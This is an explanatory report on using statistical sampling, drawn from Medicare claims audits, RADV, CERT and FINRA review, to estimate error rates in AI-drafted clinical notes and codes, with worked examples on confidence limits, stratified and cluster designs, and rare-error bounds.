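# Auditing AI-written records by statistical sampling: what carries over from medical coding and claims audits

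## How audits by sample work, and which records AI now writes

In an audit by sample, reviewers read a small, randomly chosen part of a large set of records and use it to estimate how many errors the whole set contains. Payers of medical bills in the United States rely on such audits. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, receives far more claims (requests for payment) than reviewers could compare with patients' charts. Its contractors therefore review samples and may demand repayment based on the estimate. Generative AI software now helps write those charts and claims. The same sampling methods seem a natural way to check its work, though how far they carry over depends on the kinds of mistakes the software makes and what the auditor wants to find out.

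### From a visit to a payment

A woman who has been short of breath for two weeks goes back to her doctor, who examines her and changes a prescription. Traditionally, the doctor would take notes during the visit and expand them afterwards into a clinical summary. An AI scribe is software that drafts the note from a recording of the visit instead. *Transcript-Cited GenAI Payment Model for Care Coordination Environmental Scan* (2026), a literature review from ASPE, the planning office of the US Department of Health and Human Services, describes three steps. Speech recognition turns the recording into text, language-processing software arranges the text as a clinical note, and the doctor reviews and corrects the draft.

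A medical coder then reads the note and assigns standardized codes for the patient's diagnoses and the doctor's services, and these codes go on the claim. AI is now used for this step too. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress, reports in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) that software that suggests codes for a human coder to review is already widely used, and that newer products may assign codes with no coder involved. Some AI scribes also fill in diagnosis and billing codes from the transcript, so one product can write everything between the conversation and the claim.

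| Step | Traditional author | What AI tools now do | What an auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | Clinician | Draft it from the recording | The recording, if anyone kept it; the clinician's memory |
| Diagnosis and service codes | Medical coder | Suggest or assign them | The note |
| Claim | Billing staff | Fill it with the codes | The note and the codes |

How a code affects payment depends on the patient's insurance. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, and it pays the clinician or health system more when the code is for a more complex visit. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative, Medicare pays insurance plans a monthly amount that rises with each member's risk score, which it computes from diagnosis codes. According to ASPE, clinicians share in that extra revenue only if their contract with the plan provides for it. A wrong service code therefore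 costs Medicare money mainly in the traditional program, and a wrong diagnosis code mainly in Medicare Advantage. If coded diagnoses rise after a practice adopts an AI scribe, the software may be recording conditions that busy doctors used to leave out, so the rise doesn't by itself prove error.

The main difficulty is in the right-hand column of the table. In an ordinary claims audit, the reviewer treats the note as evidence of what happened in the room and checks whether the codes match it. UTHealth Houston's *Trust, But Verify!*, guidance for staff who audit AI-drafted notes, describes a scenario in which the note of a routine follow-up visit records a regular heart rhythm and no swelling in the legs, although nobody examined the patient's heart or talked about doing so. The guidance warns that such a finding could help justify a higher level of service than the visit warranted. A reviewer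 who had only the note and the claim would find that they match.

To catch the invented examination, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the note. ASPE mentions one proposal, random audits that compare the audio with the note the clinician approved. Audio is an imperfect standard because doctors don't say everything they observe during an examination, sometimes because they would rather not say it in front of the patient, and they add these observations to the note themselves. If a finding is missing from the recording, the software may have invented it or the doctor may have added it, and the reviewer may have to ask the doctor.

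### The duties attached to the record

Federal record-keeping rules apply to a clinical note whether a person or an AI drafted it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires hospitals to keep an accurate, promptly completed record for every inpatient and outpatient, and to have a system for identifying each entry's author. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires clinicians who order or provide covered services to keep the related records for seven years from the date of service and to provide them when CMS or one of its contractors asks (*Medical Record Maintenance & Access Requirements*, 2026). CMS may revoke the Medicare enrollment of clinicians who do not comply, and a single missing record may count as an instance of non-compliance. A doctor whose hospital holds the records is not excused if the hospital fails to supply them.

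CMS also has some experience with text that clinicians insert rather than type. Teaching physicians and residents may use macros, which are commands that insert ready-made wording, but CMS considers a note insufficient if it consists only of macros. The note must describe what the clinician did for that patient on that day.

Reviewers also look for signed and dated entries, and CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) warns that Medicare may deny a claim if the entries supporting it don't meet this requirement. A signature signifies the clinician's "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". CMS revised this guidance in July 2025. According to *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*, a notice from LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, clinicians must now sign records transcribed by AI or dictation software, just as they must sign those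 transcribed by a human scribe. The 2024 version told clinicians that they need not document who transcribed an entry. If practices follow that advice for software, a signed note may not show that AI drafted it, and an auditor who wants a list of AI-drafted notes will have to get it from the practice's or the vendor's logs.

None of this guarantees that the recording will be kept. CMS's examples of supporting documents include physician orders, therapy notes and photographs, but not the audio of a visit.

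### What GAO reported in July 2026

GAO reports that 28 percent of surveyed clinicians used AI to help with documentation or coding in 2026, up from 21 percent in 2024. The figures come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February. On this question, 1,342 physicians answered in 2026 and 1,183 in 2024, all volunteers describing their own practice. Billing codes, charts and visit notes were covered by a single question, so the results don't show how many physicians use scribes and how many use coding tools. The survey also counts physicians rather than notes. A doctor who tried a scribe twice counts the same as one who uses it for every patient, so the share of American medical notes that AI drafts could be well above or below 28 percent.

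The only accuracy figure GAO reported came from a developer of coding software, which said that its own product assigned codes with more than 95 percent accuracy in a five-hospital health system and that the system's emergency departments cut their annual coding costs by more than $1 million. The same software could look good or mediocre depending on whether an auditor counts claims or codes. Suppose 95 percent of individual codes are right and a typical claim carries four. If errors fall independently, about 81 percent of claims are entirely right (0.95⁴). If errors cluster in the same claims, that share could be as high as 95 percent.

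GAO found few independent studies of how accurate these tools are. Some products do not store recordings or transcripts, so a practice may be unable to do its own study. GAO did not test any product itself, and it describes the document as a technology briefing, "not an audit product". Field studies, covered in a later section, have measured error rates in AI-written notes, but as of mid-2026 GAO thought policymakers still needed to learn how well these tools perform.

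### The vocabulary of sampling, with one example

Suppose a group practice of 40 clinicians used an AI scribe for 10,000 visits in October. Its compliance officer wants to know how many notes contain a finding the visit does not support. The 10,000 notes are the universe, meaning all the records the audit is about.

The officer needs the recording to check a note, but the vendor kept recordings for only 8,000 of the visits. The list of notes from those visits is the sampling frame, from which the officer will draw the sample. GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), a manual for the agency's evaluators, calls the records missing from a frame, here 2,000 notes, the sampling gap. The officer's findings apply only to the frame. CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023), its instructions to Medicare's audit contractors, likewise limits the estimated overpayment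 to the units in the frame. CMS lets its auditors narrow the frame on purpose, for example by dropping claims that Medicare never paid. The officer's gap is more worrying because nobody chose it, and the lost recordings might all come from one noisy clinic.

The sampling unit is the item the officer draws, here a single note. In a Medicare audit, it may be one line of a claim, a whole claim, all of one patient's claims, or all the claims from one day of treatment.

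The officer has a computer pick 200 of the 8,000 notes at random. Each note has a one in 40 chance of selection, so the 200 are a probability sample, which means that every unit in the frame has a known chance, above zero, of being selected. The officer could instead search for warning signs. UTHealth Houston lists several, including notes much longer than a clinician used to write and identical wording across visits. Pulling such notes would probably uncover more errors per hour of work, but the officer could not generalize from them to the other notes, having picked them for looking suspicious. GAO calls this a judgment sample and accepts it where the aim is only to show that a system is vulnerable.

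Say that 12 of the 200 notes turn out to contain an unsupported finding. That is 6 percent, and 6 percent of 8,000 is 480. This single best guess is the point estimate. Another draw of 200 would have given a somewhat different number, so the officer also calculates confidence limits. The usual formula starts from the standard error, a measure of how much the estimate varies from draw to draw:

standard error = √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200) ≈ 0.017

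Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives a range from 2.7 to 9.3 percent, or roughly 220 to 740 notes. If the officer repeated the audit many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges calculated this way should contain the true number. An auditor who needs only a cautious minimum can calculate just a lower limit. At 90 percent confidence, that limit is about 310 notes, and Medicare usually bases its repayment demands on a limit of this kind. These limits account only for the chance involved in drawing the sample. They do not account for notes the reviewer misjudged, and they do not cover the 2,000 notes outside the frame.

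The officer could also draw the 200 notes by stratified sampling, which means dividing the frame into groups and sampling each one separately. Auditors do this to make the estimate more precise or to review more of the records that involve the most money or risk. Suppose that 1,000 of the notes support the most expensive visit codes and 7,000 support cheaper ones. The officer reviews 100 notes from each group and finds errors in 15 of the expensive notes and 4 of the others. The estimate is 150 expensive notes with errors plus 280 cheaper ones, or 430 in total. Pooling the sample (19 errors in 200) would have given 760, which is too high because the expensive notes make up half of the sample but only an eighth of the frame.

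Cluster sampling means drawing whole groups and reviewing records inside them. If each of the 40 clinicians has 200 notes in the frame, the officer might draw 10 clinicians and then 20 notes from each. Each note still has a one in 40 chance of being drawn, and the officer has only 10 people to question about findings missing from the audio. The drawback is that errors with a common cause tend to fall in the same group. If one clinician's faulty template spoils nearly all of that clinician's notes, this design has a three in four chance of missing that clinician entirely. Otherwise, it makes the template look about four times as damaging as it is. A simple random sample of 200 would include about five notes from each clinician.

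### Three questions an audit may have to answer

An auditor can estimate how many records in a batch are wrong, as with the October estimate of 480 notes and its limits. When the auditor only needs to decide whether to accept the batch, a rule can replace the estimate. In an example from GAO, clerks have typed 2,500 questionnaires into a computer. Evaluators check 180 of them and accept the batch if no more than 6 contain a typing error. This rule has about a 5 percent risk of rejecting a batch with an error rate of 1.75 percent and a 10 percent risk of accepting one with an error rate of 5.8 percent.

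A hospital may care less about its scribe's overall error rate than about whether the scribe ever puts one patient's drug allergy into another patient's note. For rare but serious faults, GAO recommends discovery sampling, in which the auditor chooses an intolerable error rate and reviews enough records to be likely to find at least one fault if the true rate is that high. With 500 records and an intolerable rate of 1 percent (5 records), the auditor must review 225 records, nearly half the batch, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fault. In the October example, if 8 of the 8,000 notes had the allergy fault, the officer's sample of 200 would have only about an 18 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample with no faults therefore limits how common the fault is likely to be, but doesn't show that it is absent.

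GAO's manual goes too far in telling evaluators that finding one error means the error rate is at least the intolerable one. A batch of 500 records with one bad record has an error rate of only 0.2 percent, yet a random sample of 225 would include that record almost half the time.

October's confidence limits do not cover November's notes, which were not in the frame from which the sample was drawn. To apply the 6 percent to November, the officer has to assume that the process stayed the same, including the vendor's model, the templates, the clinicians and the mix of patients. That assumption is doubtful for software. ASPE describes scribes as tools that often learn from data and become more accurate over time, and if the scribe has changed, even for the better, October's figure describes an earlier version. The officer can draw a fresh sample each month to measure change, but this detects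 a change only after the altered notes are in patients' charts. The delay matters little to a Medicare contractor, which is trying to recover money that Medicare has already paid. It matters more to a hospital deciding whether to keep using its scribe, because that decision depends mainly on future notes.

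## Audit rules in force: how Medicare samples and extrapolates

When Medicare's contractors use a sample to recover money, they follow chapter 8 of the *Medicare Program Integrity Manual*. Program integrity contractors, which investigate suspected fraud and abuse, do much of this work, and Medicare administrative contractors, which process claims, collect the money. The current framework dates from CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019), and CMS revised parts of it in January, April and July 2023. CMS states that such guidance generally lacks the force of law, but the main restriction on extrapolating is in a statute.

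### When a contractor may extrapolate

Under the Medicare Prescription Drug, Improvement, and Modernization Act of 2003, a contractor may extrapolate a repayment only after finding a sustained or high level of payment error, or after documenting that educating the provider failed to correct the error. The provider can appeal the sample and the decisions on individual claims, but not the finding that its level of error was high, either within Medicare or in court, so CMS's definition of "high" matters a great deal.

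In 2019 CMS gave the example of an error rate of at least 50 percent in an earlier review. It dropped that figure in January 2023, and contractors now consider whether the rate is high "compared to similar service providers". Both versions also let a contractor rely on other evidence, such as a history of the same billing problem, information from law enforcement, allegations by employees, or an audit by the Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the Department of Health and Human Services. A contractor without any of the listed kinds of evidence must consult CMS before drawing a sample.

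The newer wording could expose a provider with a 20 percent error rate if its peers are at 5 percent, but it is less useful against a fault that peers share. If most cardiology practices in a region use the same AI scribe, and the scribe overstates the same examinations, none of them will have an unusual error rate.

Medicare also allows extrapolation when education has failed to correct a provider's payment errors, but this rule doesn't fit software well. A letter explaining the coding rules may change a doctor's habits, but an AI scribe's drafts will change only if someone edits the templates or the vendor changes the product.

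### From choosing a provider to the demand letter

CMS divides the work into eight steps. The contractor first identifies the provider, usually because something already looks wrong. (Hospitals and some other facilities can compare their billing with their peers' in a Medicare report called PEPPER.) It then chooses the period to review, considering how long the errors seem to have gone on, the number and value of the claims, and how far back Medicare may reopen them. An auditor of AI-written notes would also have reason to consider software updates when choosing the period, because an average across two versions of the product may not describe either one.

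In the third step, the contractor defines the universe and the sampling unit and builds the sampling frame. In the next three steps, it examines how the paid amounts are distributed, assesses the sample size, and designs and draws the sample. A statistical expert must approve the method in writing. CMS asks that this expert have at least one year of sampling experience with a doctorate in statistics or a related field, four years with a master's degree, six with a bachelor's, or ten with relevant coursework but no degree in the field. The contractor must also record the random numbers, or the seed value the software used to generate them, so that another statistician can rebuild the frame and draw the same sample.

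CMS sets no minimum sample size. It considers a single minimum for all situations "neither possible nor desirable", and it tells contractors to take their resources into account. It also maintains that a properly executed probability sample is always "valid", even when the claims in it are correlated. The section on correlated errors examines this position. CMS is right in the sense that a small random sample does not systematically favor either side, but the resulting estimate can still be too imprecise to be useful.

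The seventh step is the review. The contractor normally notifies the provider in writing, explains why it chose that provider, and lists the claims for which it wants records. The provider has 30 days to supply the records, but the contractor may extend the deadline. Physicians or other health professionals advise on decisions that require medical judgment. For each sampled unit, the reviewer records how much Medicare overpaid, entering underpayments as negative amounts. The reviewer enters zero where the law excuses the provider from liability.

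If the provider doesn't produce the records for a sampled unit, the reviewer treats the payment as improper. In the October example, the compliance officer left 2,000 notes out of the sampling frame because the vendor had not kept their recordings. Counting all of those notes as faulty would have raised the estimate from 480 of 8,000 notes (6 percent) to 2,480 of 10,000 (about 25 percent). Medicare can defend its rule because providers have a duty to keep their records, but for a scribe, the higher figure would mostly reflect how long the vendor stores audio.

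In the eighth step, the contractor estimates the total overpayment. Since CMS's July revision, *Updates of Chapters 4, Chapter 8, and Exhibits in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023), a program integrity contractor generally sends CMS a case summary with the extrapolated amount and waits for approval. A Medicare administrative contractor then issues the demand letter, which must explain the frame, the sampling unit, the selection procedure, and the estimate and its sampling error. It must also give the amount reviewers found on each sampled claim.

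A provider that appeals can dispute individual claims or the method. If it wins on a claim, the contractor recalculates the whole estimate. CMS says that to overturn the method, the provider must show an actual error that affects the amount, and that a contractor's departure from the manual is not enough by itself. If the method is overturned, the contractor may correct it if the decision allows it, collect only the overpayments found on the sampled claims and begin a new review, or draw a new sample for the same period.

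### A repayment demand, worked through

Suppose a contractor has a frame of 10,000 paid claims and reviews a simple random sample of 100. The mean overpayment in the sample is $40 and the standard deviation, which measures how much the overpayments vary from claim to claim, is $90. The point estimate is the mean multiplied by the number of claims:

10,000 × $40 = $400,000

The standard error of the mean is $90 / √100, or $9. Because the sample is 1 percent of the frame, a small correction, √(1 − 100/10,000), reduces it to about $8.95. For a one-sided 90 percent limit from 100 observations, the multiplier is 1.29. The lower limit is therefore

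10,000 × ($40 − 1.29 × $8.95) ≈ $284,500

CMS tells contractors to demand this lower limit in most situations. If the method performs as intended, the limit will be at or below the true overpayment in about nine out of ten audits, although CMS concedes that it cannot guarantee this in all circumstances. Contractors may demand the point estimate if it is highly precise and they have sound statistical reasons.

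Because the contractor demands only the lower limit, it does not have to determine the exact total. It can review a modest sample and give up some money in return. Only the number of claims reviewed changes in the table; the mean and standard deviation stay the same. The table also includes the corresponding upper limit, which Medicare does not use when collecting a debt.

| Claims reviewed | Lower limit | Point estimate | Upper limit |
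|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $184,800 | $400,000 | $615,200 |
| 100 | $284,500 | $400,000 | $515,500 |
| 400 | $343,400 | $400,000 | $456,600 |

A contractor that increases its sample from 100 to 400 can expect to demand about $59,000 more. Whether the larger sample is worth it depends on what the 300 extra reviews cost.

Extrapolation also magnifies the effect of each decision about a sampled claim. In the sample of 100, each claim represents 100 in the frame. If the provider persuades an appeals judge that one $200 overpayment was a correct payment, the point estimate falls by $20,000 and the demand by about $18,000. An invented finding in an AI-written note can have just as large an effect. If it makes an improper claim look justified, the reviewer records an overpayment of zero, and the contractor projects that mistake to the frame.

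### RADV and the dispute over a baseline

The corresponding audit in Medicare Advantage is risk adjustment data validation (RADV). Reviewers check whether an enrollee's medical records support the diagnoses that raised Medicare's payments to the plan. In its design for payment year 2020, CMS ranks a plan's enrollees by a risk score meant to identify likely payment errors and draws the sample from the top quartile. It samples 35, 50, 100 or 200 enrollees, depending on the plan's size. If errors vary equally, a sample of 35 gives a margin of error about 2.4 times as wide as a sample of 200.

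Sampling from the top quartile makes good use of reviewers' time, but because that quartile is the sampling frame, the estimate applies only to that quarter of the ranked enrollees. Their error rate is probably higher than the plan's overall rate, since CMS chose them for their likely errors.

CMS's authority to extrapolate from RADV samples is in dispute. RISE Health's *Federal judge vacates 2023 RADV final rule* explains that a 2023 rule introduced extrapolation for audits of payment year 2018 onward and removed the "fee-for-service adjuster". The adjuster would have accounted for errors in traditional Medicare's diagnosis codes, which CMS uses to set Medicare Advantage payment rates.

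Suppose diabetes adds $1,000 a year to a patient's costs, and 10 of every 100 diabetes codes in traditional Medicare are wrong. The average extra cost per coded patient is then $900, so CMS pays plans $900 for each patient with the code. A plan with 100 coded patients, 90 of whom have diabetes, receives $90,000, which is what their diabetes costs. If an audit removes the 10 wrong codes, the plan keeps only $81,000. Plans argue that they should owe money only for errors beyond the rate in traditional Medicare. They base this on the legal requirement that payments to plans be actuarially equivalent to traditional Medicare's costs. CMS's position in 2023 was that this requirement does not apply to the recovery of improper payments.

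In September 2025 Judge Reed O'Connor, of the federal district court for northern Texas, sided with the insurer Humana and vacated the rule because of how CMS had made it. According to Mintz (2025), a law firm, CMS gave different reasons for dropping the adjuster in 2023 than when it proposed the rule in 2018. Milliman, an actuarial firm, reports that the government argued it did not have to seek comment on its reading of the statute, and that the court found this argument "plainly fails". The decision is therefore little evidence of whether extrapolating from 35 or 200 enrollees is statistically sound. It also disrupted audits in progress. CMS had begun auditing payment year 2018 in November 2024 and payment year 2019 during 2025, and OIG had already completed some audits with extrapolated amounts (Mintz, 2025).

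Healthcare Dive reported that the government decided to appeal. Georgetown Law's page on the Fifth Circuit case, *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al*, lists the government's opening brief in March 2026, the plaintiffs' response in May and no ruling. On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed anti-fraud rules that include changes to the RADV audits. CMS estimates that the changes could recover an average of about $9 billion in overpayments per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). Comments on the proposal are due by January 19, 2027.

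An argument similar to the one about the adjuster applies to AI scribes. An auditor may find that 6 percent of AI-drafted notes contain an unsupported finding, but a hospital choosing between the scribe and its old workflow also needs the rate for doctor-written notes. If that rate was 8 percent, the scribe may be an improvement. Every false finding in a patient's chart needs to be corrected, whichever rate is higher.

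### CERT, a sample of all traditional Medicare

The Comprehensive Error Rate Testing program (CERT) estimates how much of traditional Medicare's spending is improper. It is closer to routine monitoring than the recovery audits are, because it does not begin with a suspect provider. According to CMS's *Revisions to Chapter 12 (The Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) Program)* (2026), a statistical contractor builds the universe from all valid claims that have entered the processing system. The contractor lists each claim once and leaves out later adjustments, so no claim can enter the sample twice. The program then selects tens of thousands of claims a year at random and asks the providers for the supporting records. For fiscal year 2025, CMS put the improper payment rate at 6.55 percent, or about $28.8 billion.

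"Improper" is a broader category than fraud. A claim counts as an error if no documentation arrives within 60 days of the first request, or if the records do not contain enough evidence for the reviewer to conclude that the provider delivered the service, delivered it at the level billed, and had a medical reason to do so. In its July 2026 revision, CMS deleted the chapter's instructions on potential fraud investigations because they no longer applied to the program. When a claim is found in error, the administrative contractor collects the overpayment or pays the shortfall on that claim, but does not project the result to the provider's other claims.

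The CERT rate therefore depends partly on how well clinicians document their work. AI scribes could lower the rate by writing fuller notes, even if the added text describes examinations that never happened.

Providers may adjust a claim after submitting it, so CMS tells CERT reviewers to use the most recent version that was final before a fixed date. An audit of AI-written notes needs a similar rule about which version to review. The scribe's first draft shows what the software got wrong, and the signed note shows which of those errors the clinician did not correct. If an auditor mixes the two, the error rate will be hard to interpret.

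### Brokers' messages: choosing by risk

Brokerage firms also have a large volume of records to review. Under Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers under government oversight, firms must have procedures for reviewing employees' correspondence with customers and internal messages about the firm's securities business. They may decide how much to review and which messages to read based on risk. Firms commonly search for suspicious words or phrases and also review a random selection of messages. They must keep evidence of each review, including who did it and when, and opening a message does not by itself count as a review.

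FINRA does not ask firms to project an error rate, because the aim is to catch and deal with improper messages. Searching by risk suits that aim, but the search alone cannot show how much it misses. For example, a firm's filter might flag 1,000 of 100,000 messages, among which reviewers find 50 violations. If they also read 500 of the other 99,000 messages, chosen at random, and find 2 violations, that suggests roughly 400 violations among the messages the filter passed. An estimate based on two cases is very imprecise, however. A hospital that searches AI-written notes for warning signs could likewise check a small random sample of the remaining notes.

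### After a provider finds an overpayment

A provider that audits its own AI-written claims may find that it owes money. Federal law gives it 60 days after identifying an overpayment to report and return it, or until any corresponding cost report is due, whichever is later. The duty covers overpayments received within the past six years. Under regulations that took effect in January 2025, a provider has identified an overpayment when it knowingly receives or keeps one. The provider can suspend the deadline for up to 180 days while it investigates in good faith whether related overpayments exist. It may calculate the amount from a sample if it describes a statistically valid method. These duties may change, since the November 2026 proposal also contains new requirements for returning overpayments (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*).

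When a provider discloses potential fraud to OIG, OIG's self-disclosure protocol requires a sample of at least 100 items and uses the point estimate instead of the lower limit. In the worked example, the starting figure would be $400,000, compared with the $284,500 that a Medicare contractor would normally demand.

The word "knowingly" comes from the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. A provider acts knowingly if it has actual knowledge that the information is false, or if it deliberately ignores or recklessly disregards whether it is true. The government does not have to prove specific intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed, rather than what a reasonable person might have believed. A provider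 can also be liable under the Act for the act of knowingly keeping an overpayment past the deadline itself.

Lawyers apply these definitions to AI billing tools by asking what the provider knew about the tool and what it did in response. Suppose a practice's compliance officer reports that the scribe's template adds a full heart examination to routine visits, and the practice keeps billing from those notes. The government could argue that the practice had actual knowledge that the claims the officer had checked were false, and was reckless about other claims based on the same template. Managers who avoid testing the tool because they fear the result risk an accusation of deliberate ignorance. A practice that tests the tool, corrects any faults and refunds the money has a much better argument that any remaining errors were honest mistakes.

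The government can make the second part of its argument more easily when software causes the error. A fixed template that adds a false sentence to one note has probably added it to others, so the practice has reason to look for them, whereas a human coder's misreading of one note may be isolated. A vendor's claim of high average accuracy would be a weak defense once the practice knew about a specific fault.

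Under the law, choosing not to look for errors can also count as knowing about them, so skipping audits is not a safer choice. Before drawing a sample, managers should decide who will investigate an error, how far the search will extend and who will calculate any refund.

### Two differences from monitoring an AI scribe

CMS designed its recovery audits for providers with high error rates. Two signs of this are the 50 percent example in the 2019 text and a January 2023 rule for cases in which the estimated overpayment exceeds everything Medicare paid. The estimate can be that high if nearly all the claims are wrong and the sample happens to contain expensive ones. If the lower limit is also above the total payment, the contractor reduces the demand to that total. In its April 2023 revision, CMS told contractors that estimates would frequently exceed total payments "when the true error rate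 is high".

At low error rates, the same calculation may produce no demand. If the reviewers find a single $200 overpayment among the 100 claims they check from the frame of 10,000, the mean overpayment is $2 and the standard deviation is $20. The point estimate is $20,000, but the lower limit is below zero, so the contractor has nothing to demand on that basis. Medicare can accept this result, since the sums are small and it has worse offenders to pursue. A hospital might be much less comfortable with a scribe that puts a false finding in 1 percent of its notes, which would be 80 of the 8,000 notes in October's frame.

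The two kinds of audit also differ in which confidence limit matters. A Medicare contractor has to justify taking money from a provider, so it needs the lower limit, which the true overpayment probably meets or exceeds. A hospital that wants assurance about its scribe needs the upper limit, because the true error rate is probably no higher than that. The officer's October sample gives a one-sided 90 percent lower limit of about 310 notes with errors and an upper limit of about 650.

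Suppose the hospital tolerates unsupported findings in at most 7 percent of notes, or 560 of the 8,000. The point estimate of 480 is below 560, but the upper limit is above it. If the rate in the sample stayed at 6 percent, the officer would have to review about 830 notes to bring the upper limit down to 7 percent.

The choice of limit also determines who benefits from a small sample. In a Medicare audit, the provider usually benefits, because a less precise estimate lowers the repayment demand. A vendor that could defend its scribe by citing a lower limit would benefit in the same way, and reviewing 30 notes might make the product look better than reviewing 800. If the hospital instead requires an upper limit below its tolerance, a small sample makes approval harder, so the vendor has a reason to help pay for a larger one.

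## Sampling theory and simulations: rare errors

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a hospital has a million AI-drafted notes. Reviewers compare 300 of them, chosen at random, with the recordings and find no invented examinations. If a share p of the million notes is faulty, each randomly chosen note has a 1 − p chance of being sound, and all 300 have a (1 − p)³⁰⁰ chance. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

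(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 notes the limit is just under 1 percent, so the clean sample is compatible with nearly 10,000 faulty notes in the million.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read of a zero complication rate or have not yet had a disaster with a procedure, and advised using it for more than 30 patients. The limit is one-sided; for the upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval, the 3 becomes 3.7. The one-sided numerator rises to 4.7 if reviewers find one error and 6.3 if they find two, so one faulty note in 300 gives an upper limit of about 1.6 percent.

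The same equation, solved for n, gives the number of reviews needed to see a fault at least once. For a fault that occurs in one record in 10,000, a 95 percent chance of seeing it requires about 30,000 reviews. At five minutes a note, that is 2,500 hours. An auditor needs somewhat fewer reviews when the sample is a large part of the frame. In the October example, with 8 allergy faults among 8,000 notes, the officer would need about 2,500 reviews instead of 3,000.

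All of this assumes that reviewers recognize every fault they see. If they catch only 70 percent, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.3/n, and the 300 clean notes are compatible with some 14,000 faulty ones.

The rule also applies to a random check of notes that a search for warning signs did not flag. If reviewers check 500 of 99,000 such notes and find no faults, the search could still have missed about 590 faulty ones. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) derives similar limits for audits of the items a filter leaves out.

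Some statisticians object to using the upper limit as if it were an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious limits can lead to worse decisions later, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose a hospital has reviewed 300 notes from one scribe and 3,000 from another and found no errors in either set. Comparing upper limits makes the first scribe look ten times worse, only because the hospital has tested it less. The paper recommends Bayesian analysis, which combines the sample with a prior, a description of what was believable beforehand. Choosing the prior is difficult, because after 300 clean notes, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give average error rates of 0.33 and 0.17 percent. A hospital making its own purchasing decision could reasonably base a prior on tests of similar products. I would expect few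 hospitals to accept a result based on a vendor's prior, and the upper limit at least doesn't depend on anyone's prior opinion.

### Why the usual limits fail

The formula behind the October limits assumes that estimates from repeated samples would follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. That is a poor assumption when nearly all records have no error and a few have large errors.

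In a hypothetical frame of 10,000 claims, Medicare overpaid 100 by $1,000 each and paid the rest correctly, so the true overpayment is $100,000. An auditor reviews 100 claims and calculates one-sided 90 percent limits.

| Overpaid claims in the sample | Chance of this sample | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 37% | Below $0 | $228,000 |
| 2 | 19% | $19,000 | $381,000 |
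| 3 | 6% | $80,000 | $520,000 |
| 4 or more | 2% | $147,000 or more | Above $600,000 |

Each limit should be wrong in 10 percent of audits. The upper limit is too low in 36 percent of them, because when a sample contains no errors, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, and so is the upper limit. The lower limit is too high in only 2 percent. When a sample includes several large errors, they raise the estimate, but they also raise the standard error, which brings the lower limit back down.

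This pattern is typical of right-skewed errors, with many zeros or small values and a long tail of large ones. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a 1988 review by a National Research Council panel, reports simulations by Frost and Tamura in which small overstatements were common and large ones progressively rarer. They calculated two-sided 95 percent intervals, so each limit should have failed 2.5 percent of the time. They varied the sample from 50 to 800 records and the error rate from 1 to 16 percent. Their results depend almost entirely on sample size multiplied by error rate, which is the number of errors an auditor can expect to find.

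| Expected errors in the sample | Upper limit too low | Lower limit too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | Almost never |
| 4 | 22% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 128 | 4.5% | 1.3% |

At an error rate of 1 percent, a sample of 800 records contains about eight errors, and the upper confidence limit falls below the true value roughly 14 percent of the time. The panel describes a study by Neter and Loebbecke that found the same problem in test populations built from actual audit data. They drew 600 samples of 100 items from each population. In two populations with errors in 0.5 percent of items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95.4 percent of the time did so only about 31 percent of the time.

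Right skew usually costs the government money and protects the provider when a Medicare contractor demands the lower limit as repayment. But a hospital that relies on the upper limit will too often conclude that its scribe is safe.

### Exact limits from counts

If each record is simply right or wrong, the auditor doesn't need a standard error at all. Suppose a frame of N records contains K faulty ones. The hypergeometric distribution gives the exact probability that a random sample of n will contain x of them:

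P(x) = C(K, x) × C(N − K, n − x) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. To find a 95 percent upper limit, the auditor tries different values of K and keeps the largest one that gives at least a 5 percent chance of finding no more faults than were observed. If the officer had found no faults in the 200 notes from October, the upper limit would have been about 117 of the 8,000.

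The same method can produce a lower limit where the usual formula gives none. The contractor in the previous section found one overpayment in 100 claims, which gives a hypergeometric 90 percent lower limit of 11 overpaid claims in the frame of 10,000. If each claim is either wholly right or wholly wrong, the contractor can convert that count to dollars by cautiously assuming that the overpaid claims are the ones with the smallest payments in the frame.

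Exact limits require a random sample from a known list and correct decisions by the reviewers, but no assumption about how errors are distributed. Every error counts equally, whatever its size, so a misspelled name counts as much as a wrong drug allergy.

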